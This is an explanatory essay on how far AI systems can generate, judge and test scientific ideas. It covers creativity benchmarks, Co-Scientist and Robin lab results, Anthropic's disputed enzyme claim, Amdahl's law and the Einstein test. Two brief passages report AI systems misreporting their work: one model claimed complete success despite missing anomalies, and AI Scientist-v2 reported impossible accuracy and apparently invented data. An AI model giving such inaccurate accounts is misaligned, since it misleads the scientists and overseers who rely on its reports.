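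Models did 10 to 16 percentage points better on associations and analogies than on blends. Most of the difficulty lay in finding the shared description, which Schapiro and colleagues call the abstraction bottleneck. When asked to invent new concepts, models often gave them properties that other models had already invented. Nearly every model still outscored the human participants on all the tasks, but those participants were not representative of scientists, who might do better.

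The conflict between novelty and usefulness also appears in systems that search the scientific literature for inspiration. Shahhosseini and colleagues report that giving a model relevant papers makes its ideas more accurate but tends to keep them close to well-known work. Methods that train models to be original do best in storytelling, where invented facts do no harm. *Tree-of-Ideas* (2026) describes a system that traces how several lines of research developed and looks for ideas across them. Its ideas did particularly well on novelty and grounding in earlier work, but scored lower on feasibility, at 6.28 out of 10.

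### When people supply the problem

A study that gave models specific problems to solve did not show this trade-off. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues (2025) took 1,214 papers accepted by ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and had a model rewrite each abstract as a problem without its solution. Other models then proposed solutions without access to the internet or any papers. One model drafted a solution and criticised its own draft, and a second model accepted or rejected the result. An automated judge rated more than 70% of the problems as solved and fewer than 19% of the solutions as matching the published one.

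Twenty AI researchers then compared machine solutions with published ones, without knowing which was which, on problems from papers newer than the models' training text. Leaving out ties, they preferred the machine's solution 73.5% of the time on whether it would solve the problem and 65.2% of the time on originality. They preferred it 52.6% of the time on feasibility, which is not significantly different from chance.

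These models appeared to beat researchers who had published at a top conference, but the judges only read descriptions of the methods. Nobody ran the models' solutions, and that is the step where Si and colleagues found problems. An untested method can look more promising than one whose designers had to make it work. The 70% figure from automated judging is even weaker evidence, because the judge, GPT-OSS-120B, was also one of the models that Mishra and colleagues were testing. The rediscovery rate shows that the models were mostly not repeating the published answer, though they could have been applying another familiar method.

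Mishra and colleagues also found that models did well when a problem called for methods already common in its own area and failed when the solution had to come by analogy from another field. Models were good at analogies in KOMBINE, but KOMBINE rewards any valid and surprising analogy, whereas a research problem needs one that solves it.

These studies provide little evidence that a stronger model necessarily has better ideas. When Mishra and colleagues replaced a 24-billion-parameter critic with a 120-billion-parameter one but kept the same model to write the drafts, expert judges did not significantly prefer the resulting solutions. That comparison was small, and it tested a stronger critic rather than a stronger model for generating ideas.

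The models tested are also getting old. The best in Mathur and colleagues' test date from the first half of 2025, and Mishra and colleagues used open models from the same year. *Tree-of-Ideas* includes 2026 models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3), but as judges. None of these studies tested the unreleased OpenAI model that produced the Navier–Stokes proof, so they can't show whether models' gains in solving problems have come with better ideas.

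### Can models judge ideas?

If a model could tell good ideas from bad ones, its other weaknesses would matter less, because it could generate thousands of ideas and keep the best, as FunSearch does with programs. Many researchers already use models as judges because experts are slow and expensive.

Bao and colleagues compared their human ratings with those of three such judges, all 2025 models, which used the same instructions and scale as the scientists. No judge's ratings correlated with the scientists' above 0.35 on any quality. The judges scored nearly everything a little above the middle, and telling them to use the extremes hardly changed this. All of the existing methods did about as well as guessing at picking which of two ideas a scientist had found more novel.

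In contrast, *EvoScientist* (2026) reports strong agreement between human and model judges, but it used only three human judges and its ideas were all about AI. Bao and colleagues' sample is about two thousand times larger and covers four fields, so their result deserves much more weight.

Ratings by people or models are also only a substitute for finding out whether an idea is right. *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects* (2026) cites evidence that ideas which model judges rate as more novel tend to do worse in hindsight, and that such judges reward style over substance. In the study, models proposed hypotheses about two tables that already contained the result of every possible experiment, so a program could check each claim exactly. A panel of other models first estimated how likely each claim was to be true. According to the paper, the selected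 hypotheses were true more often than the panel had predicted.

That works because everything in the experiment fits in a table. For less tidy fields, *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) describes an intermediate method, in which an automated system tries to turn each idea into a small study and judges then compare the write-ups. This would catch some of the faults that Si and colleagues described, but only for ideas that software can test.

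### Training a model on scientists' ratings

Bao and colleagues took a more direct route and trained a judge on their own survey. They started with Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion weights, and had it give every hypothesis a score, *r*, for each of novelty, feasibility and probability. The chance that a scientist ranks idea A above idea B is then modelled as

1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*ᴬ − *r*ᴮ)))

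Equal scores give a 50% chance, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. Training adjusts the weights until these chances fit the rankings scientists gave, with an extra term that pushes scores further apart when the ratings were far apart. Each scientist supplied at most four pairs, so the model learned from no more than about 27,000 comparisons per quality.

The table shows how often each judge picked the idea the scientist had rated higher, on pairs the judge had not seen. Guessing would score 50%.

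| Judge | Novelty | Feasibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model, biology | 69% | 62% | 67% |
| Trained model, social science | 64% | 62% | 67% |
| Best existing reward model | 49% | 53% | 55% |
| OpenAI's o4-mini Deep Research | 43% | 41% | 55% |

A reward model scores answers, usually so that developers can train another model on the scores. The best existing reward model had 8 billion weights, and o4-mini Deep Research could search the web. Even with these advantages, neither matched the model trained on a modest amount of the right data.

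Bao and colleagues measured how often human reviewers agree, using 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences. Two reviewers put a pair of papers in the same order 61% of the time. Conference reviewers score finished papers rather than bare hypotheses, so the results don't show that the model has better taste than a reviewer. But if experts agree on only about three pairs in five, a machine doesn't need very good judgement to match a working scientist, and no judge can agree closely with all of them.

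An accuracy of 69% is also far too low for choosing among thousands of ideas. Suppose the scores of good and bad ideas each follow a bell curve, and a good idea outscores a bad one 69% of the time. A cut-off that lets through 1% of the bad ideas would let through only about 5% of the good ones. If one idea in 10,000 is good, about one in 2,000 of those that pass will be good. A laboratory would have fewer ideas to test, but it would still need experiments to find the good ones.

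### Who chooses the problem

Research taste includes choosing which topic deserves the effort as well as ranking ideas within it. Bisht and colleagues think current systems cannot take over the choice of topic. They note that in the best-known successes, people specified the problem, provided the data and defined success. They write that this division of labour is not "merely a short-term limitation fixable with scale", because it follows from how developers design and train the systems.

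Bisht and colleagues describe an "AI scientist" as a language model equipped with literature search, tools, critics and a shared notebook, all of which start working after someone has chosen the problem. Choosing a problem involves judging what a field needs, what it has the resources to do and what might turn out to matter, and they think these judgements are hard to express as a score. Machine learning always needs a score, so researchers who use AI drift towards problems that have one, and other problems come to seem less important. This is known as the McNamara fallacy, the habit of measuring what is easy to measure and ignoring the rest.

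Solid battery electrolytes, which are materials that carry ions between a battery's electrodes, are one example. Better batteries need electrolytes that conduct well, stay stable where they touch the electrodes and are practical to manufacture. A system called MatterGen can generate candidate materials to meet whichever requirement a user specifies, but it can't work out which requirement is holding the field back, so a person who knows the field has to decide.

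Bisht and colleagues cite an analysis of 41.3 million papers by Hao and colleagues as evidence that AI already narrows what people study. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers and received nearly five times as many citations, but the range of topics that science as a whole covered shrank by 4.63%. Ambitious scientists may be more likely to adopt AI, which would explain some of the difference in papers and citations. The narrowing is small, and it reflects people's choices, so it is weak evidence of what a machine would choose if asked.

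Bisht and colleagues exempt mathematics, where a proof checker finds mistakes within seconds, and do not dispute claims that AI can work autonomously there. Yet even in mathematics, people picked the famous problems, including Navier–Stokes, and slow experiments can't explain why. Part of the reason is surely that OpenAI wanted a well-known problem solved and told its agents to solve it. The current division of labour therefore partly reflects what people have asked for, and is weak evidence about what the systems could do.

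Bisht and colleagues also cite an analysis by Ríos-García and colleagues in which the underlying model accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in agents' success and the surrounding software for 1.5%. Bisht and colleagues take this to mean that better software around a model won't repair its failures. The figures can also be read against their argument, because they mean that a better model might repair those failures, although the tasks did not include choosing a problem.

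### Can a machine learn taste from data?

Bao and colleagues' trained model is the most direct test so far of whether scientific judgement can be turned into a score, and part of that judgement clearly can. Scientists could not have written down a formula for what makes a hypothesis seem novel to a biologist, but the small model learned to predict it better than chance from a few thousand people's ratings. Other researchers are now taking the same approach. *TIGER* (2026), for example, aims to learn from researchers' taste and then generate ideas to suit it.

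The model still falls well short of choosing problems. In every pair it compared, both hypotheses addressed a puzzle that a human author had already found and thought worth a paper. It was trained on ratings of novelty, feasibility and probability, but not on the fourth rating, willingness to adopt, which comes closest to measuring whether an idea is worth pursuing. It learned how scientists rate ideas today, including their preference for likely and familiar ones. Bao and colleagues say that capturing current taste is feasible but that capturing how a field revises its taste is harder.

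Training a model on how ideas turned out would avoid copying the raters' habits. The published record shows which questions proved fruitful, at least for ideas that were published, and a model could learn to predict this from what people knew at the time. The feedback is slow, since a field may take decades to discover that a question was important, and past papers reflect the fashions of their time. But how ideas turned out can, in principle, be measured.

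Bisht and colleagues similarly want developers to train models on public peer reviews, especially reviews of research proposals, in which experts judge an idea before anyone knows the result. They also expect people to be less involved wherever someone fixes one of the problems they describe. They therefore dispute the view that more compute and better software around a model will be enough. Bao and colleagues' result supports them on this, since training on 27,000 comparisons made a 14-billion-weight model a better judge than a leading company's research system. The result gives much less support to the idea that people will keep the job of choosing which ideas to pursue, because developers can collect ratings, reviews and outcomes, and more compute can then help a model learn from them.

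## What limits AI in sciences that need experiments?

In biology, chemistry and materials science, testing an idea usually requires an experiment. AI systems have proposed drugs that worked on cells in a dish, but in the best-known cases people chose the question and did the bench work. That work is slow, which limits how quickly AI can speed up these sciences. Slow lab work is a different problem from a lack of creativity, though people often confuse the two.

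### Leukaemia drugs from Co-Scientist

*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's Co-Scientist, a group of agents that share the work of forming a hypothesis. A scientist writes a research goal in ordinary language. Some agents search the literature and draft hypotheses, and others criticise them. The hypotheses compete in a tournament, gaining or losing rating points as chess players do. Another agent rewrites the best ones, and the cycle repeats.

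Co-Scientist's ratings of its own hypotheses rose as it used more inference compute. Across 203 research goals, hypotheses from the last tenth of a run scored well above those from the first tenth, and the gains showed no sign of levelling off. But ratings by AI models agree poorly with scientists' ratings. For 11 goals, the experts who had written the goals preferred Co-Scientist's answers to those of three other models of the time. They rated its answers 3.64 out of 5 for novelty and 3.09 for impact.

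The laboratory tests are better evidence. Co-Scientist looked for drugs approved for other uses that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. Oncologists chose five of its 30 top-ranked candidates to test, and three of them, binimetinib, pacritinib and cerivastatin, inhibited leukaemia cells. All three already had some evidence behind them, and an earlier clinical trial had found that binimetinib did little for patients whose leukaemia had resisted other treatments. Co-Scientist suggested giving it to newly diagnosed patients instead. It is also hard to interpret three successes out of five without knowing how many drugs would have worked if the oncologists had picked them without Co-Scientist.

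In a harder round, the researchers asked for drugs that nobody had tested against this leukaemia, and gave the system no expert feedback. Experts picked three from the top of its list, and one of them, KIRA6, worked. It had half its maximum effect on one type of leukaemia cell at a concentration of 10 nanomolar, against 180 for the non-cancerous comparison cells, an 18-fold gap that Gottweis and colleagues emphasise. But two of the other three leukaemia types needed 870 and 1,750 nanomolar, so KIRA6 harmed the non-cancerous cells at lower concentrations than it harmed those cancers. Other researchers had already targeted the same protein in this disease, though not with this drug.

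Gottweis and colleagues also tried Co-Scientist on liver fibrosis, a form of scarring. Experts selected three of its hypotheses about proteins that help switch genes on and off. Drugs aimed at two of the three proteins reduced scarring in lab-grown liver tissue, and one of those drugs is already approved to treat a cancer.

Co-Scientist's most impressive result was an explanation of how a type of mobile DNA that can carry antibiotic resistance spreads among many species of bacteria. A research group had already worked this out but had not yet published it. Given a little background, Co-Scientist produced the same explanation in two days and ranked it first. The DNA attaches itself to the tails of different viruses, which lets it enter different bacteria.

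Since the answer was unpublished, the system probably did not simply recall it. This is good evidence that it produced a hypothesis at the level of a working scientist. But the group had already asked why one piece of DNA occurs in so many species, so the system did not have to notice that there was something to explain. The two days also cover only the hypothesis, not the experiments that confirmed it.

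### Robin and macular degeneration

FutureHouse, a non-profit laboratory in San Francisco, published its system Robin in *Nature* on 19 May 2026, the same day as Co-Scientist. Robin also analyses experimental results and uses them to propose the next experiments. The team applied it to dry age-related macular degeneration, a leading cause of irreversible sight loss that has few treatments (Ghareeb, 2026).

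Robin suggested helping a layer of cells behind the retina engulf and clear away more debris. People then tested the drugs it selected, and one that worked was ripasudil, which doctors already use for glaucoma, another eye disease. Robin next proposed measuring which genes the drug switched on, and its analysis of the results identified a gene called *ABCA1* as a possible part of the mechanism. Scripps AI Enablement's *Robin (FutureHouse)* credits the system with every hypothesis, analysis and figure in the main text of the paper.

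Robin therefore did more of the research cycle than Co-Scientist. But its makers said the result was not yet a "move-37" moment, according to The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*. The phrase refers to a startling move that Google DeepMind's AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Robin's makers also said the treatment needs further validation, since the experiments so far used cells and not patients.

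### A disputed enzyme

Several tools of molecular biology came from unusual DNA in microbes. CRISPR, the basis of modern gene editing, was first noticed as an unusual repeated sequence in certain bacteria. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced on 23 September that the company's agents had found a new enzyme system with similar repeats.

Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that about 950 agents searched a database of DNA sequences for 21 hours. They found more than 200,000 genes for one type of enzyme and picked out 20 to study more closely. One of these, in viruses that infect bacteria, had a row of short repeats next to the gene for a known enzyme and the gene for an unknown protein. Anthropic says the agents decided which leads to follow, while people gave the initial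 instructions and did the experiments.

Anthropic calls the system ART and does not yet know what it does. First experiments suggest that scientists might be able to program it, as they do with CRISPR. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*, earlier studies had already identified the enzyme, and Anthropic claims that Claude was the first to recognise the repeats and the additional protein.

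Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, disputes this. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a reprint from The New York Times, reports that his group had been sharing its research with Claude and that the announced finding matched the group's work. Cumhuriyet's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemin arkasındaki gerçek! Enzimi yıllardır çalışan biyolog açıkladı* reports that the group had studied the system for four years without publishing and had regularly used Anthropic's models for three. Mestre asks whether Claude reached the result by its own reasoning or partly through his group's data. Anthropic replies that it knows of no published description of the system, that it did not train Claude on users' conversations, and that its biologists can't see them.

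Outsiders can't check either account. If Anthropic is right, its agents took 21 hours to find a system that specialists had been studying privately for years, although the specialists may have learned much more about it. The search shows very little if Mestre's suspicion is right. Either way, the agents were looking for a known kind of oddity in a known kind of data, which Boden would call exploration. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also said that a Stanford team had independently described a comparable system, so several groups could have made such a find.

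The table shows who did what in the three projects.

| Project | Chose the question | Proposed the ideas | Chose what to test | Did the bench work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-Scientist, leukaemia | people | AI | oncologists, from the AI's ranking | people |
| Robin, macular degeneration | people | AI | AI | people |
| Claude, enzyme system | people | AI | AI | people |

### An early failure

Ding and Li's *Generative AI lacks the human creativity to achieve scientific discovery from scratch* (2025) tested an older model by giving it the role of a scientist in a computer-supported genetics laboratory and a Nobel-worthy discovery to investigate. The model made only incremental progress. It proposed no truly original hypothesis and missed the anomalies in its results, yet confidently reported complete success.

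Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* identifies the chatbot as ChatGPT-4. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, well before reasoning models, so the test is a poor guide to what AI systems can do in 2026. The study tested only one model, but its title makes a claim about all generative AI.

Some of the same weaknesses reappeared in later systems. Kosmos, which FutureHouse and its commercial offshoot released in October 2025, was accurate 85% of the time when it analysed data but only 58% of the time when it interpreted several results together, according to cpwalker in *A Second Industrial Enlightenment*. Nihar Shah of Carnegie Mellon University tested Sakana AI's AI Scientist-v2 on data to which his team had added noise. The system reported accuracy of 95% and sometimes 100%, which the noise made impossible, and it seems to have invented some of the data it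 analysed. Such overconfidence is dangerous in a laboratory, where there is no equivalent of a proof checker to catch it.

### Correlation and intervention

A more general objection is that scaling cannot enable a model to make discoveries, because the model learns from data it had no part in collecting. Duraisamy (2025), in *Active Inference AI Systems for Scientific Discovery*, argues that scaling lets a model learn any pattern in its training data, but only as correlations. Discovery depends on knowing what happens when someone deliberately changes something.

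Suppose a certain gene is active in 40 of 50 people with a disease and in 10 of 50 healthy people. The gene may cause the disease, or the disease may activate the gene. Both explanations fit these figures equally well, and a million more patients would not help if the proportions stayed the same. A drug that switches the gene off in everybody would show which explanation is right.

| If the truth is that… | Illness among people whose gene is already off | Illness after switching the gene off in everybody |
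|---|---|---|
| the gene causes the disease | 20% | 20% |
| the disease activates the gene | 20% | 50% |

The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes three levels of causal knowledge: seeing which things occur together, knowing what an action would do, and imagining what would have happened if things had been different. Duraisamy argues that current systems work mostly at the first level and only occasionally reach the second, by designing experiments.

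The distinction is sound, but it doesn't show that language models know only correlations. Much of their training text describes interventions that people carried out. A model that has read that switching off a gene cured the mice has learned the result of an intervention, just as a student does from a textbook. No text contains the result of an experiment that nobody has done, but human scientists don't have that result either until they do the experiment.

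Duraisamy also claims that human judgement will always be necessary. Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unproved, and Duraisamy concludes that no purely computational system can discover every truth about nature. But a machine does not need to discover every truth, and one connected to a laboratory is no longer purely computational. Duraisamy also argues that experimental results are ambiguous and someone has to interpret them. The Kosmos figures suggest that AI is currently weak at this, but they give no reason to think that it always will be.

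### Laboratories that run themselves

Agents can now choose experiments and carry some of them out. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes Coscientist, which is unrelated to Google's similarly named system. It connected GPT-4 to a literature search, a code interpreter and automated laboratory equipment. One of its six tasks was to find good conditions for a widely used type of reaction that uses palladium to help join two molecules. A-Lab uses robots to make inorganic materials. It starts with recipes that software extracted from published papers, then uses the results to choose what to try next. *MatOS* (2026) describes CRESt, which does something similar for catalysts and uses a model that can interpret images to work out what has gone wrong in an experiment.

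These systems intervene in the world, so the objection about passive data does not apply to them. But each uses a fixed set of equipment to pursue a goal that people chose, and *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* concludes that they are not general scientists that can work unattended.

The results from such a laboratory can also mislead its owners, as A-Lab shows. In January 2026 its developers corrected their paper, revising their claims about which materials the robots had made and how many of them were new. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) explains how errors like this can arise. An automated laboratory identifies a material from its instruments' measurements. If two materials produce the same measurements, the software can confuse them and cannot detect the mistake.

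Human scientists overlook things too, but they can notice things they were not measuring. In 1820 Hans Christian Ørsted saw a compass needle move near an electric current during a lecture, and the study of electromagnetism began with that observation. An automated laboratory with sensors only for voltage and temperature would have recorded nothing unusual. More cameras and instruments would help, but the software would still have to recognise which of many small oddities deserved attention.

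Researchers are starting to test how far a general-purpose agent can get alone. *Autonomous Science Bench* (October 2026) has an agent plan a series of experiments and shows it results only for the ones it requests. Nearly all of these results are real measurements from published experiments, whereas most earlier tests of this kind used calculated results. The agent is limited to what the original scientists measured, so the benchmark tests how well it chooses experiments but not whether it can carry them out.

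### What faster thinking buys

Gene Amdahl, a computer designer, pointed out in 1967 that speeding up one part of a program helps only as much as that part's share of the running time allows. If a fraction *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

A ten-month project might involve three months of thinking and seven of laboratory work. If the thinking becomes 100 times faster, it takes about a day. The project still takes a little over seven months, so it is only about 1.4 times faster overall. The table gives the same calculation for other kinds of project.

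| Share of the project that is thinking | Thinking 10× faster | Thinking 100× faster | Thinking takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.37× | 1.42× | 1.43× |
| 50% | 1.82× | 1.98× | 2× |
| 90% | 5.3× | 9.2× | 10× |

Mathematics moved first partly because it is nearly all thinking. In his best-known forecast, Amodei expects AI to compress 50 to 100 years of biology into 5 to 10, a tenfold speedup. The table shows that, by Amdahl's formula, this is possible only if the work that AI doesn't speed up takes no more than a tenth of the total time today. AI would therefore have to shorten experiments and clinical trials as well as thinking. Amodei lists the speed of the physical world, scarce data and regulation among the limits.

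The formula assumes that the laboratory part stays the same, but AI can already reduce it by choosing experiments that are more likely to work. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports that 22% to 35% of the proteins Claude designed to attach to a chosen target did so, compared with 10% to 15% in a typical project. At these rates, a laboratory would need to test three to five designs for each success instead of seven to ten. The designs succeeded against 14 of 15 targets. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* notes that two outside laboratories did the testing but Anthropic reported the results itself.

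If better choices halved the seven months of laboratory work in the example, the project would take about three and a half months and go 2.8 times faster, twice the speedup from faster thinking alone. Software can also do some of the analysis that takes up laboratory time. In the same report, Claude Opus 5 worked out the identity and purity of two chemical samples from raw instrument files in 23 and 19 minutes, and its purity figure of 96.4% almost exactly matched the laboratory's own.

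Amdahl's formula also concerns one project at a time. A thousand agents could think about a thousand diseases at once, but they would compete for the same lab benches, animals and patients. The number of experiments the world can run would therefore limit their progress.

### Are ideas getting harder to find?

Even without this bottleneck, each discovery seems to take more effort than it used to. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020) measures this by treating a field's rate of progress as the number of researchers multiplied by how much each one contributes. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years took more than 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s, so each one contributed less than an eighteenth as much. The paper found similar declines in researchers' productivity in farming, medicine and the wider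 economy.

Research effort in chip design rose 18-fold over about four decades, so it had to double roughly every ten years to keep progress at the same rate. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a single year. If agents can stand in for researchers, then for a long time their number will grow faster than the effort chip design requires. In fields that depend on experiments, the shortage would then shift from researchers to laboratories.

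Part of the decline in research productivity may have a cause that doesn't apply to AI. Ekerdt and Wu argued in 2024 that as research employed more people, the average ability of researchers fell by 37% to 53%, because most of the ablest people were already researchers. Copies of a model don't get worse as their number grows. But halving average ability would explain only a twofold decline, far less than Bloom and colleagues found in chip design.

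### More papers, fewer topics

So far, scientists who use AI have published many more papers without clearly making more discoveries. A study of 41 million papers by Hao and colleagues in *Nature* found that AI users publish three times as much and lead their own research groups 1.37 years earlier. But the range of topics shrinks by almost 5%, and scientists build on one another's work 22% less. Hao and colleagues think AI draws people towards questions that already have plenty of data and away from new ones with little data.

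Tim Requarth, a neuroscientist at New York University, concludes in Persuasion that the main obstacle to scientific progress is how people organise science. Funders reject about nine in ten grant applications, and universities judge researchers by how much they publish, so scientists choose safe projects that are sure to give results. Faster tools help them produce more of this safe work. Requarth cites a study of over two million preprints that links the use of language models with 36% to 60% more manuscripts per author and finds signs that some of the extra papers are weaker.

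He also quotes a former official of the US National Institutes of Health, who estimated that scientists spend about 45% of their time on administration. If AI took over all of it, they would have 1.8 times as much time for research, a bigger gain than from hundredfold faster thinking in the ten-month project. But scientists compete for grants, so if every applicant uses AI to write more proposals, funders will receive more proposals without having more money to give.

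In an essay, cpwalker makes a related argument based on the work of Joel Mokyr, an economic historian who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in economics. Mokyr argues that knowledge kept growing after the Enlightenment because institutions let people share it and build on it. cpwalker concludes that AI will produce lasting growth only if scientists have reasons to share their data, including failures and surprises.

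Gottweis and colleagues say that Co-Scientist, for example, relies on freely available papers, so it can miss work behind paywalls, and that it has little access to negative results because scientists seldom publish them. More compute won't help a model learn from unpublished experiments. Publishers and funders could make more of this work available without any advance in AI. An AI company with its own laboratory, as Anthropic now has, can also record every failed experiment there.

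Hao and colleagues studied people who use AI as a tool within existing careers. An agent has no career to protect, so whether it would also choose safe topics depends on what its developers reward.

### The case for a golden age

Noah Smith, an economist who writes the blog Noahpinion, thinks the next few decades will probably be an amazing time for science. He thinks the most important input has always been trained human minds, which take decades to prepare, and that companies can now make more researchers by building data centres. An AI can also read the literature of every field, so it can bring a method from one to another, which is how much past innovation happened.

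His best example comes from OpenAI. Thousands of agents worked through an atlas of how different cells in the mouse brain respond when scientists disrupt particular genes. Each agent took one disruption, analysed the response, searched the literature and proposed an explanation. They reproduced known findings and added new leads, some of them about brain disease. The team estimated that the same work would have taken people months to a year. Because the atlas records interventions, the agents were learning from more than correlations. The agents had so much to analyse because other scientists had already run the experiments, and the new leads still need testing.

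Smith also says that AI will almost eliminate the wait for theory, or at least cut it tenfold. One of his examples is OpenAI's claimed construction of the Standard Model, which the committee of physicists released without endorsing. But he also says that theory is usually the short part of the cycle. James Watson and Francis Crick needed about a year to work out the structure of DNA once the necessary data existed. If so, then by Amdahl's formula, faster theory shortens the whole cycle only a little. Smith's argument is therefore strongest in fields with large stores of data that nobody has had time to study, and weakest where each question needs a new experiment.

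Smith accepts that people may still be needed for some essential task, since AI seems to be improving more slowly at open-ended conceptual research. He would bet against this lasting much longer, but says it might be true for a long time.

### Slow or uncreative?

Peter Higgs and others predicted a new particle in 1964, and physicists found it in 2012. The delay came from the time it took to build a powerful enough machine, and it doesn't show that the theorists lacked creativity. Similarly, a shortage of AI-made medicines in 2027 would be weak evidence about the quality of AI's ideas, because drugs take years to pass through trials.

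Successes per experiment is a fairer measure, because it does not depend on how long each experiment takes. By that measure, Claude already does better than typical human projects on protein design. Co-Scientist's success rates of three out of five and one out of three come from samples too small to judge, and they lack a human comparison. All of these figures concern ideas about a question that someone else chose. Kosmos's difficulty in explaining its results is better evidence of a missing ability, because a faster laboratory would not have fixed it.

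Slow experiments can still limit creativity indirectly, because a model that learns from laboratory results has far fewer scored attempts to learn from than one that learns from proofs. Gottweis and colleagues plan to train Co-Scientist on experimental feedback, and how well that works will depend partly on how many experiments they can run.

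## Could an AI invent a theory like relativity?

No AI system has produced a theory on the scale of general relativity. Slow laboratory work can't explain this, because Einstein worked the theory out on paper. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has proposed a test of whether an AI could invent such a theory. Researchers have made a few early attempts at the test, but their models were far too small to give a conclusive result. Tom Zahavy, also at DeepMind, argues that language models can't do this. He correctly identifies something AI has not yet done, but he doesn't show that language models can never do it.

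### The Einstein test

Hassabis described the Einstein test at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Developers would train an AI on everything people knew up to 1911 and see whether it could come up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. According to HotNews.ro's *Șeful diviziei DeepMind de la Google estimează când va atinge AI capacitatea* (2026), Hassabis said that today's systems are like encyclopaedic experts and do not generate new hypotheses of this calibre. He expected AI that reasons much as people do within five to eight years, and thought it would combine the planning ability of AlphaGo with the scale of models such as Gemini. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a broader version that asks whether an AI can independently rediscover known breakthroughs. Testing several breakthroughs would make success by a lucky guess less likely.

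According to NewsNowGr's *Το Τεστ του Αϊνστάιν στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, Elon Musk objected that the test sets the bar too high because Einstein was an extreme exception, so a machine that passed would be superintelligent, far beyond general human intelligence. He is right that a failure would be little evidence that an AI is below the level of a working scientist, since almost no human scientist would pass either. El País' *El test de Einstein* (2026) makes a similar point about chess, where perhaps half a dozen people could have beaten Garry Kasparov when the computer Deep Blue did so in 1997. A pass would still be very strong evidence of creativity.

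The choice of 1911 also makes the test easier than it looks. In 1907 Einstein realised that acceleration mimics gravity, which he later called the happiest thought of his life, and he published the idea soon afterwards. The training data for a model with a 1911 cut-off would include that idea and special relativity. The model would still have to work out that gravity is the curvature of space and time and find the right equations, which took Einstein until 1915. A cut-off of 1904 would test more of the theory's original ideas.

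### Models that have read only old text

By September 2026, several teams had trained "vintage" models on text from before a chosen date. *Nature* reported on their work that month, and 张 (2026) describes the report in detail in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, published in China's *Science and Technology Daily*.

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900 and tried to get it to come up with quantum mechanics and both theories of relativity. He described observations that physicists could have made at the time, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. He also gave it the thought experiment about a person in an elevator that helped Einstein towards general relativity. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to the light quanta Einstein proposed in 1905.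 It may only have been repeating an idea from Isaac Newton, who thought light was made of particles and whose books could have been in the training text. The model usually failed, producing plausible physics for the period without connecting the facts.

Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford built a larger model, talkie, from English text published before 1931. They write in *Introducing talkie* (2026) that such a model could show whether an AI can arrive at inventions made after its cut-off, such as Igor Sikorsky's helicopter patent of 1935 or Turing's 1936 paper on computation. In a more modest first test, they measured how surprising nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events were to the model. The descriptions were more surprising for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s.

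They also gave talkie and smaller vintage models examples of programs in Python, a programming language invented decades later, and asked them to write new ones. With 100 tries per problem, the models solved a few. All the correct answers were one-line programs or small changes to an example. In the best case, the model was given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places along the alphabet, and wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. The vintage models did far worse than models trained on the web, but improved slowly and steadily with scale.

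Modern knowledge leaked into talkie through misdated documents and through new introductions or footnotes in old books. Levine and colleagues filtered the text for anachronisms, but facts about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency still got into an earlier version, and some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany got into the current one. 张 reports that talkie sometimes answered questions about the 1950s correctly. Yet its answers about the future express doubt that there will be a second world war and describe steamships and penny novels in 2026, according to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*. Such patchy leaks are hard to detect by asking the model a few questions.

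The tools for cleaning old text can leak modern knowledge into it. Software has to turn scanned pages into text, and the model learned only 30% as efficiently from conventional software's transcriptions as from human ones. Newer AI transcription makes fewer mistakes but sometimes inserts modern facts. Levine and colleagues also used Claude models to train talkie to hold a conversation, which could be another source of leaks.

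Leaks are a serious problem for the Einstein test, since a few sentences about curved space in a misdated textbook would reveal the answer. But testing a modern model is worse, because, as Mossel points out in *The Refutability Gap*, nobody can verify that its finding is new when the training data are secret and impossible to search.

The models are also tiny compared with the leading ones. The table gives estimates of their training compute, using the earlier formula, 6 × weights × tokens, and assuming that each model was trained on its text once. The size of Hla's model comes from AI Productivity's *Can an LLM Trained Only on Pre-1900 Text Rediscover Modern Physics?*.

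| Model | Weights | Tokens of text | Training compute | Compute used for Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machina Mirabilis | 3.3 billion | 22 billion | 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP | about a million times more |
| talkie | 13 billion | 260 billion | 2 × 10²² FLOP | about 25,000 times more |

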